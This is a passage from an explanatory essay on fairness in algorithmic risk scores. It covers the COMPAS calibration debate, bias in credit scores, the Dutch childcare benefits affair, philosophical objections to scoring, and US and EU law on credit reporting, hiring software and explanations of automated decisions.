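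Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, collect evidence that this happens in the United States. For instance, Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana, but police arrest Black people for possessing it at about twice the rate. The evidence is strongest for drugs, because surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. For violent crime, they use less direct comparisons, such as between arrests and convictions. They also point out that courts deciding on bail or parole want to know about violent crime, while a new arrest may be for something minor.

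### Why two groups cannot have the same errors

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been marked as higher risk by COMPAS. Other analysts replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race. Both findings can be true, as these invented counts show.

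| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marked high risk (60%) | 500 | 250 |
| – of whom arrested again | 300 | 150 |
| Marked low risk (20%) | 500 | 750 |
| – of whom arrested again | 100 | 150 |
| Arrested again in total | 400 | 300 |
| Not arrested again, but marked high risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Arrested again, but marked low risk | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

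In both groups, 60% of people marked high-risk and 20% of those marked low-risk are arrested again, so the score is calibrated. But the base rate, the share of all people who are arrested again, is 40% in group A and 30% in group B. As a result, people in group A who are not arrested again are more than twice as likely as those in group B to have been marked high-risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that no scoring method can avoid this. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *P* the average score of the people who will be arrested again, and *N* the average score of everyone else. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

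*p* = *p* × *P* + (1 − *p*) × *N*, so *N* / (1 − *P*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *P* and *N* were the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation would be too, so the base rates would have to be equal. The only exception is a perfect score, where *P* is 1 and *N* is 0. The left side is then 0/0 and puts no limit on *p*. The proof also covers human judges who estimate risks. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no labels. If a label is equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, the two groups cannot have the same error rates.

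Even so, a calibrated score can sometimes lead to equal error rates, though people often assume it can't. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows that this is possible because the score and the decision based on it are different things. Say a court detains anyone with a risk above 45%. A new score marks 300 people in group A as high risk, of whom 180 will be arrested again, and 275 in group B, of whom 135 will be. A high-risk mark therefore means a 60% risk in group A and 49% in group B, while a low-risk mark means 31% and 23%. All four percentages are correct, so the score is calibrated. The court detains everyone marked high risk, and in each group this means detaining 20% of those who would have stayed out of trouble and releasing 55% of those who would be arrested again.

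But this makes the court's decisions worse. In group B, the court now detains 40 more people who would have stayed out of trouble and 15 fewer who would not have. Reich and Vijaykumar find that better data make such solutions easier to achieve, and that one exists for COMPAS.

American credit scores fail both tests. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked the credit files of more than 25 million people to census and tax records. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. So the score underestimated the risk that Black borrowers would fall behind. (A later version of Blattner and Nelson's study found no such gap among mortgage applicants.) But among 25-year-olds who had never fallen behind and did not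 do so later, Black people scored over 30 points lower than white people, according to Horwich's account of the same research, *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (2026).

Calibrating the score within each group would lower the scores of Black borrowers on average, including those who always pay. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans had a debt at least 90 days overdue on their credit file, compared with 36% of white Americans. The most common source was unpaid bills for things like phones and electricity. Income and wealth explained at most about a third of the gap. Removing every mistake from the files would help many individuals but leave most of this gap.

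### Does fairness make courts less accurate?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the idea that a court that treats groups alike must accept worse predictions, and so more crime. They trained models on the COMPAS data and required them to mark Black defendants as high risk about as often as others. Measured against new arrests, accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else. They argue that much of this loss is not real, because arrests overstate how often Black defendants offend. In the example of the two groups with the same crime rate, a model that treated the groups alike would look less accurate when checked against arrests, but it would predict crime more accurately.

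They show that the measured loss of accuracy is unreliable, but not that the true loss is zero. By their own account, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so nobody can check how accurately either model predicts crime. The requirement also replaced some errors with others. One kind fell by more than 80% in every group, while the other more than doubled for Black defendants. The article describes the two kinds inconsistently, so it is hard to tell whether the change would lead courts to detain more harmless people or release more dangerous ones.

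Khern-am-nuai found something similar in an earlier mortgage study. A model adjusted for fairness approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, and its accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. But the study measured accuracy as agreement with lenders' past decisions, so some of the model's apparent errors may have corrected mistakes the lenders made.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

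The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it scored applications for risk with a model trained on past correct and incorrect applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. They could see the score but not the reasons for it. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, and the Dutch data protection authority later ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Low-income families also tended to get higher scores.

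If parents who were checked could not produce every document, or could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. For families on low incomes the benefit covered most of the cost of childcare, so the debts could run to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of the normal repayment plans. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and some lost their homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,100 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2020, although this does not show that the debts were the cause. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

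An accurate model would have spared the parents whose paperwork was in order. But the model predicted incorrect applications, which are not necessarily fraudulent. For example, a mother whose childcare costs €13,000 a year might get €12,000 in benefit and have to pay the other €1,000 herself. If she can prove only €800 of that, a model that flags her claim as incorrect is right, and the authority then asks her to repay the full €12,000 because of a €200 gap.

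A model that accurately picked out deliberate fraud would have protected her and most of the other victims. To build one, the authority would have needed reliable records of who had committed fraud, but it had a history of incorrect applications. Even an accurate model would not have helped the families whom no score had picked out. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it, as they did to more than 200 families at one agency in 2014.

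In October 2019 the highest administrative court in the Netherlands changed its reading of the law and allowed the authority to reclaim benefit in proportion to the mistake. Under that rule the mother would owe about €200, whether or not the model had flagged her.

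## What can be wrong with a score that is right?

Even if the authority's model had been perfect, the Dutch mother with the €200 gap would have received the same demand for €12,000, so her complaint is about the repayment rule. Other people object to scoring itself, and several of their objections would still apply if every record were accurate and every probability calibrated.

### Accurate records of past injustice

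Injustice can make data false, as when managers underrate the women who work for them. It can also change the facts that accurate data record. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives the example of Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers pass over applicants with Black-sounding names. A lender refuses him a mortgage because of his income. If the lender replaces income with predictors found by machine learning, such as credit history, health and marital status, the same discrimination may still count against him, even though all the data are correct. Low pay makes it harder to keep up with bills, the stress of discrimination damages health, and men with low pay are less likely to marry.

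In Hellman's terms the lender compounds an injustice, meaning it takes the injustice or its direct effects as a reason for acting and so makes the victim worse off. Her clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman, Amy, more because her partner abused her. The price is accurate, because abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, and those who leave are in particular danger. Hellman holds that compounding an injustice always counts against a decision, but that other reasons may outweigh it. People don't have to stay with an abusive partner, for example, even if that partner was once abused too. Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more. If only one insurer refrained, it might lose customers to rivals, so she suggests that a law may have to bind them all. Many American states have such a law.

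Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that most scores wrong people in this way. Suppose a state releases prisoners early if a personality test shows they are unlikely to be violent, and one man fails because childhood abuse shaped his personality. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the state is not using the abuse. Eidelson thinks it owes this man what it owes any other prisoner who is as badly off, as responsible for his situation and as dangerous. Much of a credit score works the same way, since missed payments would predict default even in a society without discrimination. Hellman stood by her view in a published reply and suggested that they may just have different intuitions.

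Eidelson also objects to accurate selection because of its effect on a society that is already unequal. When people of one race or sex hold most of the worse positions, employers learn to expect less of others of that race or sex, and the expectation can fulfil itself, as in Coate and Loury's model. People who are short of money and contacts have few others to turn to when their relatives and neighbours are short of them too. These harms come from the pattern of inequality, whatever caused it, so the objection would apply even to an all-knowing employer that always hired the people who would do best.

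Imperfect predictions can widen an existing gap between groups, even when they are calibrated. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for 60 jobs. In group A, 40 people would do the job well. In group B, only 20 would, because its members went to worse schools. An all-knowing employer would hire those 60 people. A real employer sees only who has a degree. In both groups, 60% of graduates and 10% of non-graduates would do well, so a prediction based on degrees is calibrated for each group. But group A has 60 graduates and group B has 20. If the employer picks 60 of the 80 graduates at random, it will hire about 45 from group A and 15 from group B, so group B gets a quarter of the jobs instead of a third.

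Eidelson's argument is about consequences, so evidence about consequences can defeat it. He considers a bank that could lend to more Black applicants by relaxing its criteria. If many of the new borrowers then lost their homes, the stricter criteria might be better for equality. He also accepts that his argument gives no special claim to an equally poor applicant whose group is not disadvantaged by any pattern.

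More accurate models can widen gaps between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares a conventional statistical model with machine learning for predicting defaults on American mortgages. Machine learning predicted better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to get a lower risk estimate from it than from the conventional model. If both models are calibrated, their average estimates are the same, so lower estimates for some borrowers mean higher ones for others. In a simulated mortgage market, lenders using machine learning accepted slightly more borrowers, and the gap in acceptance between groups narrowed a little, but the gap in interest rates widened. Most of the change came from the model capturing in more detail how the data relate to default, and little from it inferring people's race, so removing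 data that reveal race would probably leave most of the wider gap in place.

### Judging a person by people like her

A lender refuses the woman with 100 points because of what other people with similar files did. She may feel that this is the wrong way to judge her. But the legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote that the idea that people are wronged by sound generalisations "may not even be plausible" (quoted in Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, 2018). Beeghly gives the example of a lost five-year-old in a grocery store who looks to a stranger in a uniform for help. The child judges the stranger by the group the stranger seems to belong to, and does nothing wrong.

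Evidence about one person also depends on generalising from others. The missed payment is the woman's own, but it counts against her only because other people who missed payments later defaulted. A loan officer who believes her explanation is relying on whether other applicants who sounded sincere repaid their loans.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, thinks that treating people as individuals means respecting their ability to make their own choices, which is compatible with generalising about them. As Beeghly explains his account, anyone judging a person should give reasonable weight to any relevant and available evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and should not treat her choices as if she had no say in them. A lender can estimate a borrower's risk of default at 10% and still recognise that she can choose to repay. A score that counts her own payments gives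 her choices some weight, which a score based only on her neighbours' payments would not.

A scorer with little information can easily meet this standard. Beeghly criticises a similar rule, under which people need only use the relevant information they can reasonably get, because a bigot who has led a sheltered enough life can satisfy it. A lender could meet the standard in the same way if its application form had no space to explain a missed payment, because it would have no evidence that a hospital bill was the cause. Treating people as individuals therefore has to include giving them a chance to be heard, which a lender can do while still using its score.

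### Traits that people did not choose or that seem irrelevant

Some scores count things that other people did. COMPAS drew on a 137-item questionnaire that asked whether a defendant's parent had been in prison. In the exchange published by Brubaker and colleagues, Fourcade and Healy write that it seems fundamentally unfair to rate somebody as riskier for that reason, however well it predicts. Hellman, discussing a similar case, is less sure that it is wrong to compound a misfortune, such as growing up in a criminal family, than to compound an injustice, but she does not rule out that both are wrong.

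Even a record of someone's conduct can reflect other people's decisions. Fourcade and Healy point out that banks cut credit card limits during the 2008 financial crisis, and many people's scores fell although they had done nothing different. Suppose a bank cuts the limit of the woman who owes $700 from $1,000 to $750. She now uses 93% of her limit, so her score on the toy scorecard drops from 100 points to 60, and her estimated risk rises from 10% to 31%.

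Other traits look arbitrary. Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if a customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A, according to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*. They also imagine an online shop that charges users of one web browser more because it finds that they look less closely at prices. Discrimination law may not help these customers, because it covers traits such as ethnicity and sex. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that such pricing can still be unfair, for example if it worsens social inequality. Paying a little more in one shop because of a browser is only a nuisance, but if every lender and employer used the same trait, it would shut people out, like the rule about purple shoelaces.

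Lack of choice cannot be the whole objection, though. Nobody chooses poor eyesight, yet few people think it unfair to bar someone who cannot see the road from driving. The link between eyesight and crashes is obvious, and the rule protects others. With apartment numbers, customers can only guess at the link, so they can't tell whether the insurer is charging them for a real danger, for being poor, or for something else.

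An insurer could use more relevant data, but it would have to collect them. Fourcade and Healy observe that people want scores to be based on records of the behaviour in question but dislike the surveillance this requires. A driver may welcome a device that proves she drives well, yet resent a speed camera as an attack on her liberty. An insurer that replaces apartment numbers with telematics gets a more relevant score, but it may also learn where its customers go at night.

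### Losing the group as well as the loan

In *The Person of the Category* (2022), Krippner and Hirschman argue that scoring makes it harder for people to protest together. They compare two American campaigns against sex discrimination. Insurers set prices by class, such as unmarried women of 20 who drive for pleasure, and women went on challenging these prices even after some states had banned pricing by sex. In lending, protest faded soon after scoring arrived in the mid-1970s. The National Organization for Women's task force on credit dropped its plan to sue because the problem had, in Krippner and Hirschman's words, "slipped from view".

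Congress had also just outlawed sex discrimination in lending, which might explain the lack of protest even if scoring played no part. Krippner and Hirschman reply that scoring let the discrimination continue by other means, and that feminists knew this at the time. Comparing credit with insurance cannot settle the question, because the two industries also have different regulators.

Fourcade and Healy reply, as they did to Krippner's review of their book, that classes and scores are two forms of the same thing. The toy scorecard has three characteristics, each with three possible values, so a lender could print it as a table of 27 classes. Four classes score 100 points, and everyone in a class has the same three traits. Scoring also produces labels that people could rally around, such as "subprime borrower".

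Krippner and Hirschman accept the arithmetic, and they now say that scoring makes collective action less likely rather than impossible. But they maintain that people experience the two systems differently, and the size of real scorecards supports them. With fifteen characteristics of four values each, the table would have more than a billion classes, far more than there are borrowers in the United States, so few people would ever meet a member of their own class.

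Brubaker worries more as scores become more accurate. He points out that categories such as sex and age were rough substitutes for things firms could not measure, so some people got better terms than their own records would have earned them. A more precise score ties what people get more closely to their records. Brubaker expects even a perfectly impartial system to change the form of inequality without reducing it.

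However, Fourcade and Healy say that a central demand of the civil rights movement was for people to be judged by what they do. Women who no longer pay more because they are women have lost a reason to organise, partly because they won that change.

### Predicting a problem without solving it

An institution can know who is likely to fail and still not know what to do about it. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision on the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and other documents, they conclude that such systems "fail on their own terms". One of the recurring flaws they identify is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. They argue that people should consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer explains how it avoids these flaws.

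Suppose a school can give one pupil a tutor. Ali has an 80% chance of dropping out because he has to earn money for his family, and a tutor would lower it only to 78%. Bea has a 40% chance because she is failing maths, and a tutor would lower it to 15%. A perfectly accurate risk score ranks Ali first, but a tutor would reduce Bea's risk over ten times as much. The school needs to know how much a tutor would change each pupil's chances, which the score doesn't measure.

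For more than a decade, Wisconsin's public schools have received warnings, based on a score of this kind, about pupils who may not finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that the score ranked pupils accurately by risk. To test whether the warnings helped, they compared pupils just above and just below the cutoffs between risk levels. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out zero effect.

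They also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking at pupils' schools and districts instead of scoring individuals. This holds even if the individual predictions are very accurate and good ways of helping exist, because where pupils go to school is so closely related to whether they graduate. Wisconsin could then spend the money on the schools where the most pupils drop out, without labelling any child. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader case that developers treat many such systems as prediction problems, although using one is an intervention in people's lives.

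For some decisions, however, a forecast is enough. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought with deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The first decision depends on whether dancing causes rain, while the second requires only a forecast. A lender's decision is like the one about the umbrella, because the lender loses $1,500 on a default whatever the cause. The comparison fails if the loan's price helps to cause the default, since carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains.

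A lender that refuses the woman with 100 points may also never have asked whether it could safely lend her a smaller amount or set a later payment date. It can argue that, as a business, it has no duty to find out. A school or a benefits office cannot argue this, because its purpose is to help people.

### What would take the score's place?

Whether a score should be abolished depends partly on who would decide instead. American lenders without scores refused to lend in whole neighbourhoods, and hiring managers without scores excused a foreclosure or held it against an applicant depending on their own experience. Human decision-makers, like algorithms, generalise from past cases and use traits that people did not choose. Eidelson cites evidence that algorithms predict better than judges whether defendants will flee, partly because judges give too much weight to the current charge. In its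 2007 report, the Federal Reserve concluded that scoring had made credit more available, including to minority borrowers.

The most direct evidence comes from a field trial in child protection. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a team decides whether to investigate the family. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether the team saw a risk score for the child. Among children whose teams had access to the scores, hospital treatment for injuries was about 30% less common, and racial gaps in families' contact with the agency were smaller.

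The workers did not simply follow the scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that having the score let them pay more attention to the details of the report. The benefit therefore came from combining the workers' judgment with the score, and the trial does not show that the agency could make decisions from the score alone. It also does not settle Eubanks's worry that such scores may scare families away from help they need.

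The comparison with human discretion is the strongest defence of scoring where somebody has to choose, as employers do when there are fewer jobs than applicants. Home insurers would not need to sort customers at all if every insurer had to charge one price and mortgage lenders kept most owners from dropping their cover. The alternative to a score in home insurance is therefore pooling, so showing that a human underwriter would do worse does not justify the score.

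None of these objections is a reason to reject scoring everywhere. Eidelson's point about unequal societies applies to every accurate score, but it applies equally to an employer who picks the best applicants by interview, and he says the problem is not really about algorithms. Krippner and Hirschman's objection applies to every score with many inputs, but people turned down by a hundred managers for a hundred different reasons have even less to organise around, and no shared formula to challenge. All judgement of people relies on comparing them with others like them, so the objection to doing this is a reason to let people explain themselves, not to stop scoring.

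The remaining objections are to particular uses of a score. It is hard to defend charging a woman more for life insurance because her partner abused her, or keeping a man in prison longer because his father went there. A warning that a child will drop out does little good if the school has no help to offer. The same score can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. A child-protection team may use a family's risk score to decide whom to visit and help. If a landlord used that score to turn the family away, it would be just as accurate, but the children could be left with nowhere to live.

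## What can rules on accuracy and disclosure fix?

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), an American landlord who turns a family away because of a report he bought about them must tell them so and name the company that sold it. Like most rules on scoring, the law is meant to ensure that the information is true and that people can find out what others are using against them. It doesn't address whether landlords should judge tenants this way.

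### What an American can do about a wrong file

The FCRA covers companies that collect information about people and sell reports on them, such as credit bureaus and background-check firms. They must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" and let people see their own files. If someone disputes an entry, the company normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it cannot confirm. A lender, insurer or landlord who refuses someone or charges her more because of a report must send her a notice of adverse action, which names the reporting company and explains her right to a free copy of the report. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes further duties for employers, who need an applicant's written permission to get a report and must give her time to object before rejecting her because of it.

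Suppose the woman with 100 points on the toy scorecard gets such a notice, asks for her file and finds that the missed payment belongs to somebody else. If the bureau deletes it, she has 140 points and gets the loan. The law has undone the error harm, apart from the weeks she waited. But this works only if she acts on the notice and the bureau investigates properly.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has accused one credit reporting agency of not investigating disputes properly. It says the agency merely forwarded them to the lenders that had supplied the entries and accepted the lenders' replies, ignoring other evidence. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), a court dismissed the claim that this was an unfair practice, because the regulator had only speculated that it made reports inaccurate. The claims under the FCRA survived, and Orrick's *District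 court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) reports that the court allowed an amended version to proceed in October 2025.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must also give its main reasons, and "your score was too low" does not count as a reason. With the toy scorecard, the lender could list the items that lost the woman the most points. She lost 40 for the missed payment, and 20 each for her card balance and the age of her oldest account. The lender need not tell her that another 20 points would have been enough.

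An error in a credit record can cost people money without their ever getting a notice. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that an insurer has to send a notice only if the customer would have paid less had the insurer ignored her credit record. Suppose an insurer charges drivers with the best credit scores $1,500 and would charge $2,000 if it ignored credit. A driver who should have one of the best scores gets a middling one because her file contains a stranger's missed payment, so she pays $2,000. The error costs her $500, but the insurer doesn't have to notify her.

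These laws cover the accuracy of records and the reasons given for decisions. They don't generally require a score to be calibrated or to rank people well. They leave that to the lender, who has an interest in avoiding losses.

### Is a match score a consumer report?

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* will help decide whether job applicants have rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act when software scores them. Eightfold sells recruiting software to more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. In January 2026 two Californian applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it on behalf of themselves and others like them. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) says that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard low scorers before anybody reads their applications. The applicants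 cannot see or correct the data behind the score. They have to prove that Eightfold sold consumer reports without following the Act's rules, but not that the score is biased or wrong.

The FCRA defines a consumer report broadly, to include any information from a consumer reporting agency about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living" that someone uses or expects to use in deciding whether she can get credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply such reports to others.

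The plaintiffs say Eightfold does this. They quote its marketing, which describes data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub and the profiles of more than a billion people. The software labels applicants as a "team player" or an "introvert", according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs add that Congress worried in 1970 about computers reducing a person's life to "impersonal 'blips'". They also rely on 2024 guidance in which the CFPB said the law could cover hiring scores. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) points out that the withdrawal doesn't change the statute.

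Eightfold answers that it is a software company and that the FCRA does not cover its product. According to the summary in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), employers build the software into their own personnel systems and use it internally to analyse information that applicants provide. On this account, the score is more like a recruiter's notes than a report from outside. Polenberg (2026) argues similarly in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* that a company selling database software does not become a credit bureau because its customers store personal data in it, and that Eightfold's software produces a score only when somebody runs it. Polenberg thinks responsibility should lie with whoever controls the system, and that legislators should write any new rules.

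Comparing Eightfold's software to a database assumes that the software does not evaluate applicants, which is the point in dispute. The comparison would fit if Eightfold only checked CVs against criteria the employer had chosen. If Eightfold adds information about the applicant from elsewhere, it is acting much like a background-check firm. The hardest case is in between, where the software reads only the applicant's own CV but evaluates it with a model trained on other people's careers. The withdrawn guidance suggested that even this could count as evaluating information on consumers. ZwillGen thinks a court may find that the software is an ordinary internal tool if most of the data come from the employer, but it also notes that using an algorithm does not by itself take a report outside the law. The court must also consider an exemption for information that comes solely from a company's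 own dealings with the person.

Eightfold had the case moved to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. She heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the end of that month. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, which would come to $1 million to $10 million for 10,000 applicants.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could find and correct false facts, such as a job recorded as ending in 2021 when it ended in 2024. They would have more trouble disputing a score such as 2.5 out of 5, because it is a forecast about one person and no record exists that could prove it wrong.

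### When a score is harder on one group

Discrimination law can address some harms that remain even when files are accurate. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group. The firm can defend the practice by showing a business need for it, unless an alternative would meet that need equally well while disadvantaging the group less.

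Suppose a lender can choose between two scorecards that predict default equally well. With the first, it would approve 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, and with the second, 58 and 38. Under disparate impact law, a lender that chooses the first has to justify its choice. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, the lender never has to compare the scorecards. Neither rule removes the second scorecard's 20-point gap if no equally accurate scorecard has a smaller one. Disparate impact law compares approval rates, so it addresses unequal error rates only indirectly, and no calibrated score could equalise all error rates between groups that default at different rates.

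The federal government has been retreating from this doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed lending rules under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not cover disparate impact. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing the doctrine contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The article confuses two states' AI laws, however, so it is a weak source for the details. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and job applicants can still sue without the government's help. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention the doctrine, which leaves borrowers more dependent on regulators and courts.

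*Mobley v. Workday* shows how far private lawsuits can go. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. Workday's clients include more than 60% of the Fortune 500. In 2024 the court let him sue Workday as an agent of those employers. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains how the court distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet. A company that makes a spreadsheet is not responsible if an employer uses it to remove everyone over 40, but Workday's software, if the plaintiffs are right, does part of a recruiter's job by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. The court has since allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, but only if Workday's AI assessed them, not if the employer screened them on its own criteria.

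In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended case. She held that California's discrimination law could protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly runs the software from its headquarters in California. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept a claim that the software treats gaps in a work history as a sign of illness or disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says the claims are false and that its software looks only at qualifications. No court has decided whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs have asked the court to certify a full class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November, and Strydom gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

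The plaintiffs also need evidence, much of which they cannot get. In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday can keep its bias tests of one tool confidential, because its lawyers had organised the tests to give legal advice. The plaintiffs can still obtain facts about how the tools perform, but the court also refused to make Workday hand over applicants' data, because the data belong to the employers. Another vendor, pymetrics, made outside scrutiny easier by sharing four million decisions with researchers, who found racial gaps in them.

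Colorado tried to put the burden on companies instead. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, assess the risks, and tell people when an AI system would help make an important decision about them. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the act would force it to build the state's opinions into its products. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general. He did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

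On 14 May Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Epstein Becker Green, the new law drops the risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments and concentrates on notice and disclosure. The state published draft rules in August and took comments until 26 October, and xAI can renew its challenge once the rules are final. Applicants in Colorado should learn more about how companies judge them, but the companies will be required to do less to prevent unequal results.

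### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to look at the case.

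Credit scoring used to fall outside this rule, because the company that calculates the score does not make the lending decision, and the lender may not know how the score works. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court hearing the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The case began when a German woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but said that the data it weighed and the weights were trade secrets.

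A lender that turns down everyone below 120 points would clearly be drawing strongly on the score, while a lender whose loan officers often make exceptions might not be. The ruling therefore gives lenders a reason to let staff use their judgement, though some may be tempted to have an employee sign off on whatever the score implies.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to understand how her data had led to that result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a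 court or data protection authority, which decides how much the woman can see.

From an explanation of this kind, the woman with 100 points would learn that any one of three changes would have given her at least the 120 points she needed: no missed payment, use of less than half her credit limit, or an account more than eight years old. This is more useful than the American list of reasons because she learns how far she has to go.

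### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act bans some systems, including social scoring, and puts strict duties on others that it calls high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts CVs as high-risk. Insurers fall under these duties only when they use AI to price life or health insurance, so the duties would not cover the credit scores that raise home insurance bills, even if European insurers used such scores.

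Whoever develops a high-risk system or substantially changes it has the heaviest duties. That company must manage the system's risks, document it, and have it assessed against the act's requirements. The training data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The system must be appropriately accurate, and the company must state how accurate it is. A bank that only uses the system must monitor it and assign someone who can overrule it.

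Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and that banks welcomed the delay. Companies that break the rules could then face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Isaca, a professional association for IT auditors, calls the remaining year the last chance to correct bias in time, because retraining a model and revising its data take months.

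The same package of amendments made it easier to look for unequal errors. Since July 2026, companies may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (IT Finanzmagazin, *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr*, 2026). They must restrict access to the data and delete them after the check. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race except on mortgages, so they often have to guess it from names and addresses to run such a test.

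Better training data will not help everyone who is scored inaccurately. A duty to use representative data may improve the formula, but it does not add loans to a credit file that lists few. Blattner and Nelson traced much of the gap in accuracy between American groups to such thin files.

### When every rule has been followed

Group B, the borrowers whom a lender wrongly rated at a 14% risk of default and charged 30% interest, would get little from any of these rules. Their files are correct, so they have nothing to dispute. The lender can truthfully explain that it charged them more because of their score. If it has to state how accurate the score is, it can report that it predicted 140 defaults and observed 140, and an employee who oversees the system will see the same figures. To find the mistake, the lender would have to offer 10% interest to some of them, chosen at random, and none of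 these laws requires this. The AI Act requires developers to guard against feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after they are in use. A lender that replaces its scorecard every two years could argue that this requirement does not apply.

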